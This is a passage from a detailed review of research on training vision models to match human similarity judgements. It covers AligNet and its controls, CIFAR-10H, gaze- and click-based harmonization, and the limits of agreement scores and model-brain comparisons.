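For ViT-B, the researchers also compared how UnAligNet and AligNet changed the distances between photographs. The units are the same as before, and negative numbers mean images moved closer together.

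| Relation between the two images | UnAligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | +1.78 | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | +1.45 | −1.51 |
| Same superordinate category | −0.83 | −0.75 |
| Different superordinate categories | −0.10 | +0.40 |

Images that share only a superordinate category moved closer together in both versions. This is consistent with the 20 points ViT-B gained on coarse-grained triplets without human choices. Surprisingly, UnAligNet moved images of the same kind of thing apart, as the first two rows show.

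A likely reason is that SigLIP learned to match each picture with its own text, which rewards it for using details such as colour and style to tell apart two photographs of the same thing. People have little need for those features when comparing a dog, a spoon and a canoe, so a map fitted to their choices would give those features less weight. This would explain why human judgements about very different objects changed how ViT-B treats two photographs of a red panda. It also fits the ratings described earlier, in which people agreed with the AligNet version on the pairs where the two versions differed most.

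### Accuracy from one example

The human choices made much less difference to practical accuracy. In one-shot tests, the aligned teacher gave better results than the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. A statistical test on the accuracies showed that a difference this consistent would be unlikely if the choice of teacher had no effect (p < 0.01). But the differences were much smaller than those between AligNet and the unmodified models. The researchers attribute the few-shot gains largely to the teacher and the distillation method.

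The human judgements therefore make a positive but modest contribution here. The 110 comparisons are not fully independent evidence for it, because all the AligNet students learned from the same fitted teacher. If that fit happened to be a good one, all the students would benefit.

This result also complicates the obvious explanation for the one-shot gains, which is that moving photographs of the same kind of thing closer together should help a classifier that sees only one example. UnAligNet moved them apart in ViT-B, yet UnAligNet students as a group did almost as well as AligNet students. Photographs of the same kind of thing may still have remained neighbours. ViT-B had trained on ImageNet's labels and probably started with each class tightly packed, so photographs in a class could spread out a good deal before mixing with other classes. The students may also have learned from SigLIP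 to represent details that their original training had taught them to ignore, which would help with unfamiliar tasks such as telling bird species apart.

### The choice of triplets

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet's cluster-based sampling of triplets with two alternatives. Random triplets gave consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy. Triplets with two photographs from one ImageNet class and one from another did as well as the cluster-based ones.

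Selecting two similar images and one different one is therefore important, but it doesn't require human-informed clusters. Class labels also come from human judgement, but they record what an object is called, not how similar it is to other objects.

The success of class labels is less surprising because there are so many clusters. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 500 clusters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an average cluster has about as many photographs as two classes. The researchers call the clusters superordinate categories, but most must be far narrower than "animals".

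A student can learn from such triplets that lizards are more like dogs than trumpets are, because the teacher's probabilities contain this information even when the odd one out is obvious. Suppose the teacher's similarity is 4 between two poodles, 2 between a lizard and each poodle, and 0 between a trumpet and each poodle.

| Triplet | Two poodles stay together | First poodle and third image | Second poodle and third image |
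|---|---|---|---|
| two poodles and a lizard | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| two poodles and a trumpet | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The third image is the odd one out in both triplets, the lizard in one and the trumpet in the other, so the hard labels would be the same. The soft labels differ, and to match them the student has to place the lizard closer to the poodles than it places the trumpet. The student can therefore learn broad structure from triplets built from narrow classes.

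### More photographs or more triplets

Some of AligNet's improvement over the unmodified models could also come from the extra training on ImageNet photographs. This can't explain its advantage over UnAligNet, which uses ImageNet photographs too. ViT-B and DINO had already trained on these photographs and still improved on one-shot ImageNet, which suggests that the extra training isn't the main cause.

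Experiments with smaller datasets support the same conclusion. The researchers varied the number of photographs over three orders of magnitude and the number of triplets over four. One-shot accuracy rose only slightly as photographs were added. The number of triplets mattered more, but its effect eventually levelled off. Cutting either number by a factor of 100, to about 13,000 photographs or 100,000 triplets, preserved most of the benefit. If the students had improved mainly by seeing more of ImageNet, such a large cut in photographs should have reduced the benefit much more.

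However, these experiments measured few-shot accuracy, so they don't settle how much of the gain comes from the human judgements on BREEDS, where the students had probably seen most of the test photographs during retraining. A direct control would be to continue each student's original training on ImageNet, without a teacher, for as long as AligNet training lasts.

### Human choices without a teacher, and a student without earlier training

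When the researchers retrained DINO and SigLIP ViT-B directly on the 4.7 million human choices in THINGS, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the unmodified model in almost every setting they tried. This happened even though AligNet works with far fewer than ten million triplets, which suggests that 4.7 million could be enough.

If the smallest AligNet dataset was three orders of magnitude smaller than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, it had about 1,300, fewer than the 1,854 in THINGS, and still worked. That would weaken the usual explanation that THINGS has too few photographs. The paper mentions two other differences: THINGS uses random triplets, which also did badly in the sampling test, and it records single choices instead of probabilities. The failure is therefore evidence against using single choices on random triplets, not against the value of human judgements.

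The ViT-B that started from random weights nearly matched the pretrained students on THINGS and BREEDS, but not on few-shot tasks or the ImageNet variants. The researchers conclude that THINGS and BREEDS are closely related to what AligNet teaches, while the other tasks depend heavily on earlier training. But this network learned only from the aligned teacher, so its results don't show whether the human choices or SigLIP's own similarities made it good at BREEDS. Testing that would require a second network trained from random weights on UnAligNet.

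### The missing comparison for distribution shift

The claims about robustness rest mainly on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. The researchers compared AligNet models with unmodified ones on both tests, and with other training methods, such as adversarial training, on ImageNet-A. But neither the article nor its supplement describes results for UnAligNet students on these tests. The one-shot results are a poor substitute because BREEDS tests broad categories and the human choices mostly concern such categories, so the choices could well have a larger effect there.

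Muttenthaler and colleagues take two results on BREEDS as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters more there than the teacher does. SigLIP-So400m improved after training on labels it had helped to produce, and some students overtook it on Entity-30. But six of the seven UnAligNet students overtook their unaligned teacher, which had no human data, scoring above its 50.24% on coarse-grained triplets. The BREEDS gains could also come from the sampling of triplets, the retraining on ImageNet or the students' earlier knowledge.

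The gLocal experiments are better evidence because they used no teacher and left the network's weights unchanged. The fitted map still raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L on Entity-13 by 6.6 points. Human choices therefore probably contribute to AligNet's gains on BREEDS, although their share is unknown. There is no comparable evidence for ImageNet-A.

In an independent comparison of nine AligNet models with their unmodified versions, Mahner and colleagues found that average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.579. The retrained models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, slightly better (an average correlation of 0.404 against 0.352). Either gain could be partly due to SigLIP, so the comparison doesn't show how much comes from the human judgements.

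Even a clear advantage over UnAligNet wouldn't show that the information had to come from similarity judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort images into very broad classes, without any human similarity judgements. These networks matched the human similarities in THINGS better than DINO, CLIP or networks trained on 1,000 classes did. A few broad labels may therefore provide much of what AligNet gets from millions of odd-one-out choices.

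### What a decisive control would need

The simplest useful experiment would use the public code to compare existing kinds of student model trained on AligNet with the same kinds trained on UnAligNet, testing both on BREEDS and ImageNet-A.

A fair comparison would also have to match how confident the two teachers are, because fitting the map to human choices changes the scale of the teacher's similarities as well as their order. Suppose the unaligned teacher's similarities for dog and cat, dog and car, and cat and car are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.03. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31, which are so close that a student learns very little from them. If the similarities were ten times larger, the probabilities would be 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. Muttenthaler and colleagues report a teacher temperature of 1 and mention no separate setting for UnAligNet. Some of UnAligNet's disadvantage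 could therefore come from the scale of its similarities, which a better temperature would correct without any human data.

A further control could be borrowed from research on visual attention. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) retrained a Vision Transformer on records of where people look in pictures, and trained a second copy on the same amount of data with the records shuffled among the pictures. The first copy matched human gaze better than the second on all five measures, so the gain depended on the content of the human data and not just on extra training.

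For AligNet, the equivalent would be to shuffle which photograph goes with which THINGS object before fitting the teacher. But a teacher fitted to shuffled choices would probably be worse than one with no fitting, so it would be easy to beat. A harder test would fit the teacher to artificial choices based on broad category labels, such as animal, food and tool, and keep the photographs, the triplets and the teacher's average entropy the same. If students of the human-fitted teacher still did better on BREEDS and ImageNet-A, people's similarity judgements would be contributing something that the category labels don't. If both groups of students did equally well, the gain would come from broad categories, which researchers could take from a dictionary of nouns instead of collecting human judgements.

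## Do other kinds of human data help, and when does imitating people do harm?

People can provide information that category labels leave out, such as how unclear a picture is, which part of it identifies the object, and how alike two similar pictures look. Researchers have trained networks on each of these. The results suggest that human data help when they contain the distinctions a task needs, and that otherwise making a network more human-like can have no benefit or do harm.

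### Disagreement over labels

Image collections usually record one label per picture, even if people disagree about what it shows. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead collected many people's labels for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people find some hard to recognise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 200 pictures each, giving 511,400 usable answers, or about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

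They then trained networks to match the share of people who chose each label. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.60, but the first gives "dog" 0.39 and "truck" 0.01, while the second gives "dog" 0.01 and "truck" 0.39. If the target is the single label "cat", both have a loss of −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If the target is the human split, the loss is 0.68 for the first network and 2.15 for the second. Training on the split therefore penalises unreasonable mistakes more than reasonable ones, which training on single labels can't do.

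Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional network designs on either the human splits or single labels, using 9,000 pictures at a time. Training on the splits raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-Far, from 49.4% to 51.4%, but the networks still misclassified almost half of its pictures, which show less typical members of the categories, such as a gazelle for "deer" or a zebra for "horse". The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, which was a clearer improvement than the gains in accuracy.

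To test whether the human content of the labels mattered, the researchers took networks already trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and trained them further with different targets. One alternative was mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels and needs no more human data. Another labelled every picture in a category with the average distribution of human answers for that category. The table shows the cross-entropy (lower is better) for three of the eight networks. "People" means human answers to pictures held back from training, and "new" means 2,000 newly collected pictures with ordinary labels.

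| Training target | VGG: people / new | DenseNet: people / new | PyramidNet: people / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Average split for the category | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.32 |
| Split for each picture | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.28 / 0.34 |

Models trained on the split for each picture matched people's answers best. On new pictures, though, they did little better than models trained on the category averages, and PyramidNet did slightly worse. Most of the practical benefit seems to come from knowing which categories people generally confuse, and ten short lists of probabilities are enough to record that. Similarly, a few broad labels might replace much of the human data behind AligNet.

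The paper also claims that the human splits protect networks against deliberate attacks, but the evidence is mixed. After an attack that shifts every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss, accuracy was higher with human splits for five of the eight networks (by up to 12 points), lower for two and the same for one. After a stronger attack that repeats such steps, accuracy was 0% with single labels and 1% with human splits. The human splits made this attack harder by slowing the rise in loss, but accuracy was still too low to be useful.

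Collecting 50 answers for every picture is expensive. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the disagreement, so researchers could collect extra answers for only those. AligNet avoids most of this cost for similarity judgements by relying on VICE's estimates.

### Where people find the evidence

A network can give the right label for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a fish from the hands of the angler holding it. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on, then trained networks to rely on the same parts as people.

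Their human data came from ClickMe, an online game. Players marked the parts of a picture that seemed most useful for recognising the object, and a partner, the network VGG-16, tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps of how often players marked each pixel in 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People tended to mark animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the spade of a shovel. The maps record deliberate choices, not eye movements, and some players may have learned to mark whatever helped VGG-16.

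For each network, the researchers computed a comparable map from the gradient of its output, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by the agreement between people. DenseNet-121 scored highest of the 84 networks, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

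Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, the more accurate ones tended to agree less with people. Fel and colleagues suggest that these networks may have become better than people at this task, or that they may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as features that happen to accompany an object. The researchers consider shortcuts at least as likely.

Their training method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

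classification loss + λ₁ · (distance between the network's map and the human map) + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

Before comparing the maps, the method rescales each one to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then keeps only the positive values, which mark the most important regions. It compares the maps at several resolutions, so a network gets some credit for relying on the right region even if the exact pixels differ. For pictures without a human map, training uses only the other two terms.

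The harmonizer raised a Vision Transformer's agreement with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0 gained agreement but hardly any accuracy. The researchers report checking that their training settings alone did not make VGG-16 and ResNet-50 better than published results. They don't mention a similar check for the Vision Transformer, so some of its extra accuracy may come from the settings.

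They also tested how people and networks use the important regions. Each of 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the important regions became visible, the harmonised Vision Transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training had not included this task.

These results show that a network can become more accurate and more human-like at the same time, so the trade-off among existing networks isn't inevitable. But the pictures all came from ImageNet, so the study doesn't show whether the method helps with unfamiliar images. Fel and colleagues also didn't test it on large models such as CLIP.

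*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, the gaze experiment described earlier, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* both continued this line of work in 2026. The second study tested whether a model's agreement with people predicts how easily people can interpret its features. Interpretability correlated strongly with agreement on broad similarity, but not significantly with agreement on image regions (correlations of 0.14 to 0.30). The p-values for image regions correspond to only about six models, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a model that relies on the right part of a picture doesn't necessarily organise concepts as people do.

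### How alike two similar pictures look

The THINGS judgements compare different kinds of object, so they contain little about pose, position or number. The judgements behind DreamSim, a similarity measure that Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, depend on such details. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), people judged which images were more similar in about 20,000 triplets from text-to-image models. The researchers then fine-tuned the vectors of several vision models on these judgements. DreamSim measures the distance between two images as the cosine distance between their vectors.

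Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, fine-tuned general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINO on human judgements of this kind and tested them on other tasks. According to the summary in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), the models improved at counting objects, retrieving pictures of a particular object and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to each object). These tasks depend on where things are and how many there are, and people take layout and position into account when they compare similar pictures.

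The gains did not extend to every task. For others, including those with medical images and frames from 3D environments, Sundaram and colleagues claim only that performance is "widely preserved", which suggests some losses. It makes sense that judgements of everyday scenes would help little with reading a medical scan.

Even among everyday pictures, researchers have to choose comparisons carefully. Wang and colleagues, who collected the judgements about named aspects such as colour and pose, found random sampling from large image collections unsuitable because it typically produces triplets in which one picture differs from the others in every respect, or in which the pictures are too different to compare usefully. But people also can't reliably judge differences that are too subtle. A large set of judgements on badly chosen triplets could therefore teach a model less than a smaller, better-designed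 set.

Human judgements may not be necessary for the simplest visual properties. *From Images to Perception* (2025) trained PerceptNet, a network modelled on early stages of biological vision, to reconstruct pictures. The distances between its internal representations correlated strongly with human judgements, although it had never trained on any. The match was best at the stage corresponding to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Moderate noise, blur and sparsity (having few units active at once) improved the match, while too much regularisation reduced it.

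Training for classification can have the opposite effect. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), standard ways to improve a classifier, namely larger models, longer training, stronger regularisation and more heavily altered training pictures, all reduced agreement with human ratings of distorted images. One possible reason is that a classifier benefits from ignoring the blur and noise that people have to notice when they rate image quality.

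### Why low agreement can accompany good learning

More human-like representations do not always make a model better at learning from few examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, models with middling human agreement did worse than models with high or low agreement. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who wrote the paper, had predicted this U-shaped relationship from information theory.

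Their argument treats learning as a conversation. A person wants to teach a model about an unfamiliar animal, an okapi, but can only answer questions such as "Is it more like a zebra than a goat?" The model uses each answer to place the okapi relative to animals it already represents. Every answer is reliable if the model arranges animals as the person does, but some answers will mislead it if its arrangement differs.

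A model that agrees with the person on half of such comparisons learns nothing, because any answer is as likely to mislead as to help. But a model that disagrees on every comparison can learn as well as one that always agrees, because once it is clear that the answers are always reversed, the model can reverse them back.

Let ε be the share of comparisons on which person and model disagree. The information in one answer, in bits, is

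C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the minimum number of answers needed is proportional to 1/C.

| Agreement with the person | Bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |

Labelled pictures carry the same kind of information as comparisons, since a label implies that a picture is closer to some examples than to others. A model that needs fewer comparisons should therefore need fewer labelled examples.

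Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this prediction on CIFAR-100, with between one and 80 examples per class. The most human-like models learned best, followed by the least human-like, and those in between learned worst. The order was the same on difficult and unusual images. The table shows average accuracy for the five models that agreed most with people, the five closest to the average and the five that agreed least, by one of the paper's three measures of agreement.

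| Test set | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

Grouping the models in fives exaggerates the relationship. Across all 491 models, after correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between agreement and accuracy on these test sets were only 0.17 to 0.24 by the same measure, so agreement explained at most about 6% of the variation. For one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, the U-shaped relationship explained about 20%. The relationship was weaker for small pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure agreement.

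The theory may not explain the U shape, though. In the theory, the low point is at 50% agreement, and models do better below it because they reverse the human order. In the experiment, the researchers centred the U on the average model. Even a model with random vectors should agree with people on about half the comparisons, so few real models are likely to be far below 50%. If the least human-like models were close to 50%, the theory would predict that they learn worst, not that they beat the average.

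Differences between families of models could produce the same shape. All the BEiT models, a type of Vision Transformer, had very low agreement with people but learned well from a few examples, while almost all the MobileNets, which are small networks, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly. BEiT's vectors may contain a lot of useful information but weight it differently than people do. A classifier trained on those vectors learns its own weights, so it can work well even if the distances between the original vectors don't match human judgements.

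### Which distinctions the human data contain

The theory also treats every disagreement as random and every comparison as equally useful, but a real task depends on particular comparisons. A classifier that has to separate otters from warthogs gains nothing from a model that agrees with people about otters and spoons. High agreement on one set of judgements therefore doesn't guarantee good few-shot learning, as the naive transform's effect on CLIP showed.

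Counting is another example. A transformation fitted to THINGS can discard the number of objects in a picture, whereas training on comparisons of similar pictures made models better at counting. The two experiments used different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But the results fit the idea that a model keeps or gains the distinctions its training rewards and can lose the others.

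In some fields, people don't know the distinctions a model needs to learn. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where a model should reflect physical laws, not human intuitions. The same problem could arise in medicine. If a network detects a disease from a faint pattern that doctors overlook, training it to rely only on the regions doctors mark would probably make it worse. But if the network were using a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the same training would help. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring the network's agreement with doctors, so they have to test it on scans where the label no longer predicts the disease.

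### Copying human errors and biases

Training on human answers transfers mistakes as well as knowledge. The CIFAR-10H networks predicted people's confusions much better after training on the splits in people's answers, which was the purpose of the experiment. They did slightly worse on held-out pictures from the same collection, where cross-entropy with the correct labels was 0.17 for DenseNet and 0.13 for PyramidNet, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 after further training on single labels. Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, so the higher cross-entropy means the networks became less certain of the correct labels.

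In this case, imitating people's errors was mostly useful, because someone who mistakes a blurry cat for a dog reveals that the two look alike. Other human errors reveal nothing about the picture. Born and colleagues cite research showing that judgements depend on what a person has just seen, and that adding an inferior option can change which of the others people prefer. They want future models to include more of these effects, which makes sense if the aim is to predict human behaviour. They also mention removing the effects from the data instead, which would suit a model meant to describe the objects themselves.

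Social bias is a more serious concern. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained to match people may reproduce or even amplify social biases in the human data, but they did not measure this. CIFAR-10H can't be used to test it, since all ten of its categories are animals or vehicles. A suitable test would use photographs of people to compare a model before and after retraining, for example to see whether retraining makes it place women closer to nurses and men closer to doctors.

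Averaging many people's answers reduces individual mistakes but not a bias that most of them share. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that it can also produce an arrangement that matches no individual well. Errors can spread further when a model replaces human participants, which Born and colleagues describe as increasingly common. In AligNet, for example, any stereotype that the teacher model learned from the original judgements could reach every student model.

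## What can a high score for agreement with people conceal?

A high score for agreement with people doesn't prove that a model has succeeded in imitating them. A model can make the same choices as people for different reasons, and the agreement may hold only for the pictures and people in the test.

### Fitting can make different models look alike

Researchers often fit a linear map to human choices before scoring a model. Fitting raises the scores but also brings them closer together. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan scored 20 vision models on THINGS using increasingly flexible fits.

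| What the researchers fitted | Lowest score | Highest score | Average of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | 53.7% | 43.2% |
| One weight per dimension | 39.9% | 55.8% | 49.4% |
| A map that reduces each vector to 30 numbers | 51.2% | 59.4% | 55.7% |
| A full linear map | 50.7% | 59.6% | 55.5% |

Fitting a full map narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 17 points to nine. Before fitting, CLIP ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on images and text, scores six points lower than ViT-L/16, a Vision Transformer trained to classify images. After the full map is fitted, they score 59.6% and 59.3%, so two very different networks look equally human-like.

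Avitan and Golan tested whether the top scorer in such a contest is the best model by running contests in which they knew the right answer, a method known as model recovery. They first fitted all 20 models to the human choices in THINGS and adjusted each model's temperature until its simulated answers varied as much as people's answers, which match the majority answer about 67.8% of the time.

They then picked one fitted model as the source and used its probabilities to simulate participants' answers to new triplets. For each of the 20 original models, including the source, they fitted a new map to these answers and used it to predict the answers for other photographs. The evaluation succeeded if the source ranked first. They used each of the 20 models as the source with 30 random samples of triplets, which made 600 tests for each amount of data.

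Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The evaluation identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million triplets, about as many as THINGS contains, it identified the source less than 80% of the time.

Adding ten more models, most of them trained on images and text, lowered the figure to about 70%. The winner had the same kind of training as the source (labels, images alone, or images with text) in only 73.7% of contests. Cutting every model's vectors to 500 numbers didn't help, so the extra values to fit in longer vectors weren't the cause.

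A model can be worse than another model at predicting answers it generated itself, because it has to relearn its map from a limited number of noisy choices. Avitan and Golan found that the model that generated the answers was harder to identify if fitting it to people had greatly changed its arrangement of objects. NASNet and EfficientNet B7, for example, start far from the human arrangement and need large changes. CLIP ResNet-50 starts closer and often predicted the answers best even when another model had generated them. The penalty on large changes to the map probably favors models that start close to the human arrangement.

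Sources were also harder to identify when their fitted vectors varied along many independent directions, perhaps because such vectors are harder to relearn from noisy answers.

Models that haven't been fitted to human judgements are easier to tell apart but predict those judgements poorly. A flexible fit improves the predictions, partly by removing the differences between models that researchers want to measure.

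This matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model processes images as people do than to someone who only wants to predict people's choices. For prediction, it is enough to use whichever fitted model does best on new objects.

This objection doesn't apply directly to the AligNet students' scores, because the students had no map fitted to them before the tests. But retraining is itself a very flexible kind of fitting. The students' nearly identical scores afterwards show only that the retrained models predict people's judgements better, not which of them was most human-like to begin with.

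There are good reasons to allow some fitting, and psychologists did so long before these networks existed. As Born and colleagues recount, Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances in a space can match human judgements very well if the dimensions are weighted differently in different contexts. A network might process images much as people do but weight its features differently, and a test without fitting would penalise it for that.

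The recovery figures also depend on the choice of the 20 models. But real comparisons with people are harder in one respect, because the process in people's heads is not among the candidates. Even an evaluation that always identified the source when it was a candidate would then show only which model comes closest to that process.

A better experiment would use triplets on which the fitted models disagree. If two models give different answers to only 5% of random triplets, about 500 of 10,000 human judgements on random triplets would help to decide between them. All 10,000 would help if the researchers selected only triplets on which the models disagree. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this strategy in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Muttenthaler and colleagues did something similar when they asked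 people about the images on which the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of ViT-B disagreed most. A model-recovery test beforehand would show whether the planned number of judgements is enough to tell the models apart.

Another option is to compare the arrangements without fitting a map between them. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gave an algorithm two tables of distances between the THINGS objects, one from human judgements and one from a model. The algorithm had to match each object in one table to the same object in the other, using only the distances. The share of correct matches measures how similar the two arrangements are, and no fitted weights can inflate it.

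### Predicting in only one direction

Comparisons between models and brains have a similar weakness. Researchers usually test whether a network's features can predict the activity of recorded neurons. They fit a regression that gives more weight to the features that help, so features with no counterpart in the brain hardly affect the score.

A high score for agreement with people can hide large differences between a model and the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that a weighted combination of network features can predict responses in brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. But the individual network units that respond most strongly to those categories don't show the stable response patterns of the brain regions.

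In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the usual test by asking how well recorded neurons predict a model's features. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces and chairs, against various backgrounds, plus 300 images of the same objects in other styles, including outlines and drawings.

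The researchers could predict the neurons' responses fairly well from the models' features, but they could not predict many of those features equally well from the neurons' responses. When they compared neurons from two brains, they found no such imbalance. They conclude that the models recognise objects partly with features that the brain may not use.

The comparison between brains makes it less likely that noisy recordings caused the imbalance. But a network may have many thousands of units, and a small sample of neurons may fail to predict features that the whole brain contains. To check this, researchers could record more neurons and see whether the predictions keep improving. They could also take an equally small sample of units from one network and test how well it predicts a second network of the same type.

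*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) examined the imbalance in SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled images. The responses of 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques to 3,200 images explained only 12% of the variation in the network's units.

The researchers then retrained the network with a penalty that changed how its variation was distributed over independent directions. They describe this distribution by

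λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

where λᵢ is the share of the variation along the i-th most important direction. If α is 0.5, the tenth direction has about 32% as much variation as the first. If α is 1.5, it has only about 3%. A larger α therefore concentrates the variation in fewer directions. In the networks with the largest α, between 1.2 and 1.6, the neurons explained 29% of the variation in the network's units.

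This shows that training can reduce the imbalance, but not that the network became more like a brain. A network with fewer independent features is easier to predict from almost anything. The network also became worse at predicting the neurons. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, but it appears larger from their other figures. The harmonic mean of the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%. Together with the 12% and 29%, this implies that the share of neural variation the network explained fell from somewhere above 40% to about 33%.

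A model can give the same answers as people even if it has features they don't use. Suppose people compare a dog, a cat and a car only by how much each is an animal or a vehicle. A model that also represents a grid pattern in the background could still choose as they do.

| Object | Animal | Vehicle | Grid pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The model's dot products are 4 for dog and cat, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car, so it picks the car, as people do. But nobody could predict the grid feature from the two human features, because the dog and the cat differ only in the grid feature. If the grid pattern were three times as strong in the pictures of the dog and the car, their dot product would be 9, and the model would pick the cat. A model that agrees with people on one set of pictures may therefore disagree with them on pictures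 in which a feature they ignore is stronger.

However, a model's odd-one-out score can still be valid when neurons predict the model's features poorly. If no linear map is fitted first, the score is a stricter test than a regression, because every feature contributes to the dot products and can cause a mismatch. A fitted map could hide the grid feature by giving it no weight. AligNet could weaken the feature itself, but only if the feature makes the student's similarities differ from the teacher's on the training images.

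The neural results also come from animals recognising or viewing objects, not from people comparing them. But the two kinds of evidence seem related. York University reports that model features that match the brain also predict human behaviour better. Mahner and colleagues found that models whose dimensions are more widely shared agree better with people and also better predict the responses of macaque neurons.

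Researchers could run the reverse test on AligNet by using the dimensions behind people's THINGS choices to predict each number in a model's vectors, before and after retraining. If the whole representation has become more human-like, the predictions should improve. But they could also improve just because the vectors have fewer independent directions, so a control would have to reduce that number by the same amount without using human data.

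The result would also need a realistic target. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from each other. The same variation could limit how flexible the fit is. Avitan and Golan suggest such limits, citing *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) as an example. If a simple transformation is enough to match one animal's neurons to another's, a model shouldn't need a more flexible one.

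### Testing on familiar material

AligNet's training photographs come from ImageNet, as do those in the Levels and BREEDS tests, which also group ImageNet classes using WordNet. A student model could therefore score well partly because it was trained on the same material. The effect of such overlap depends on whether a test shares photographs, categories or human answers with AligNet.

| Test | Photographs | Categories | Human judgements |
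|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Same collection | Same classes | New |
| BREEDS | Mostly the same, almost certainly | Same classes | None, uses category labels |
| THINGS | Different | Partly the same | Same dataset as the teacher |
| Arrangements and ratings | Chosen for other experiments | Partly the same | New |
| ImageNet-A | New | Same classes | None, uses category labels |
| One-shot scenes, textures and land use | Different collections | Mostly new | None, uses category labels |

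For Levels, the overlap probably explains little of the improvement in broad judgements. The students may have seen the photographs, but not the participants' answers. Training on ImageNet is not enough on its own, since ViT-L had trained on it and still did little better than guessing on coarse-grained triplets. UnAligNet students also trained on ImageNet and did worse than AligNet students.

The WordNet groups had a limited role. They determined which photographs appeared together in Levels, but people chose the odd one out. AligNet's own triplets came from clusters of the teacher's vectors, not from WordNet.

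Class-boundary triplets are an exception, because the grouping almost determines the answer. They also have the same format as AligNet's triplets, so the student models had already been trained on this kind of comparison. But the largest gains were on coarse-grained triplets, which are less like the training examples.

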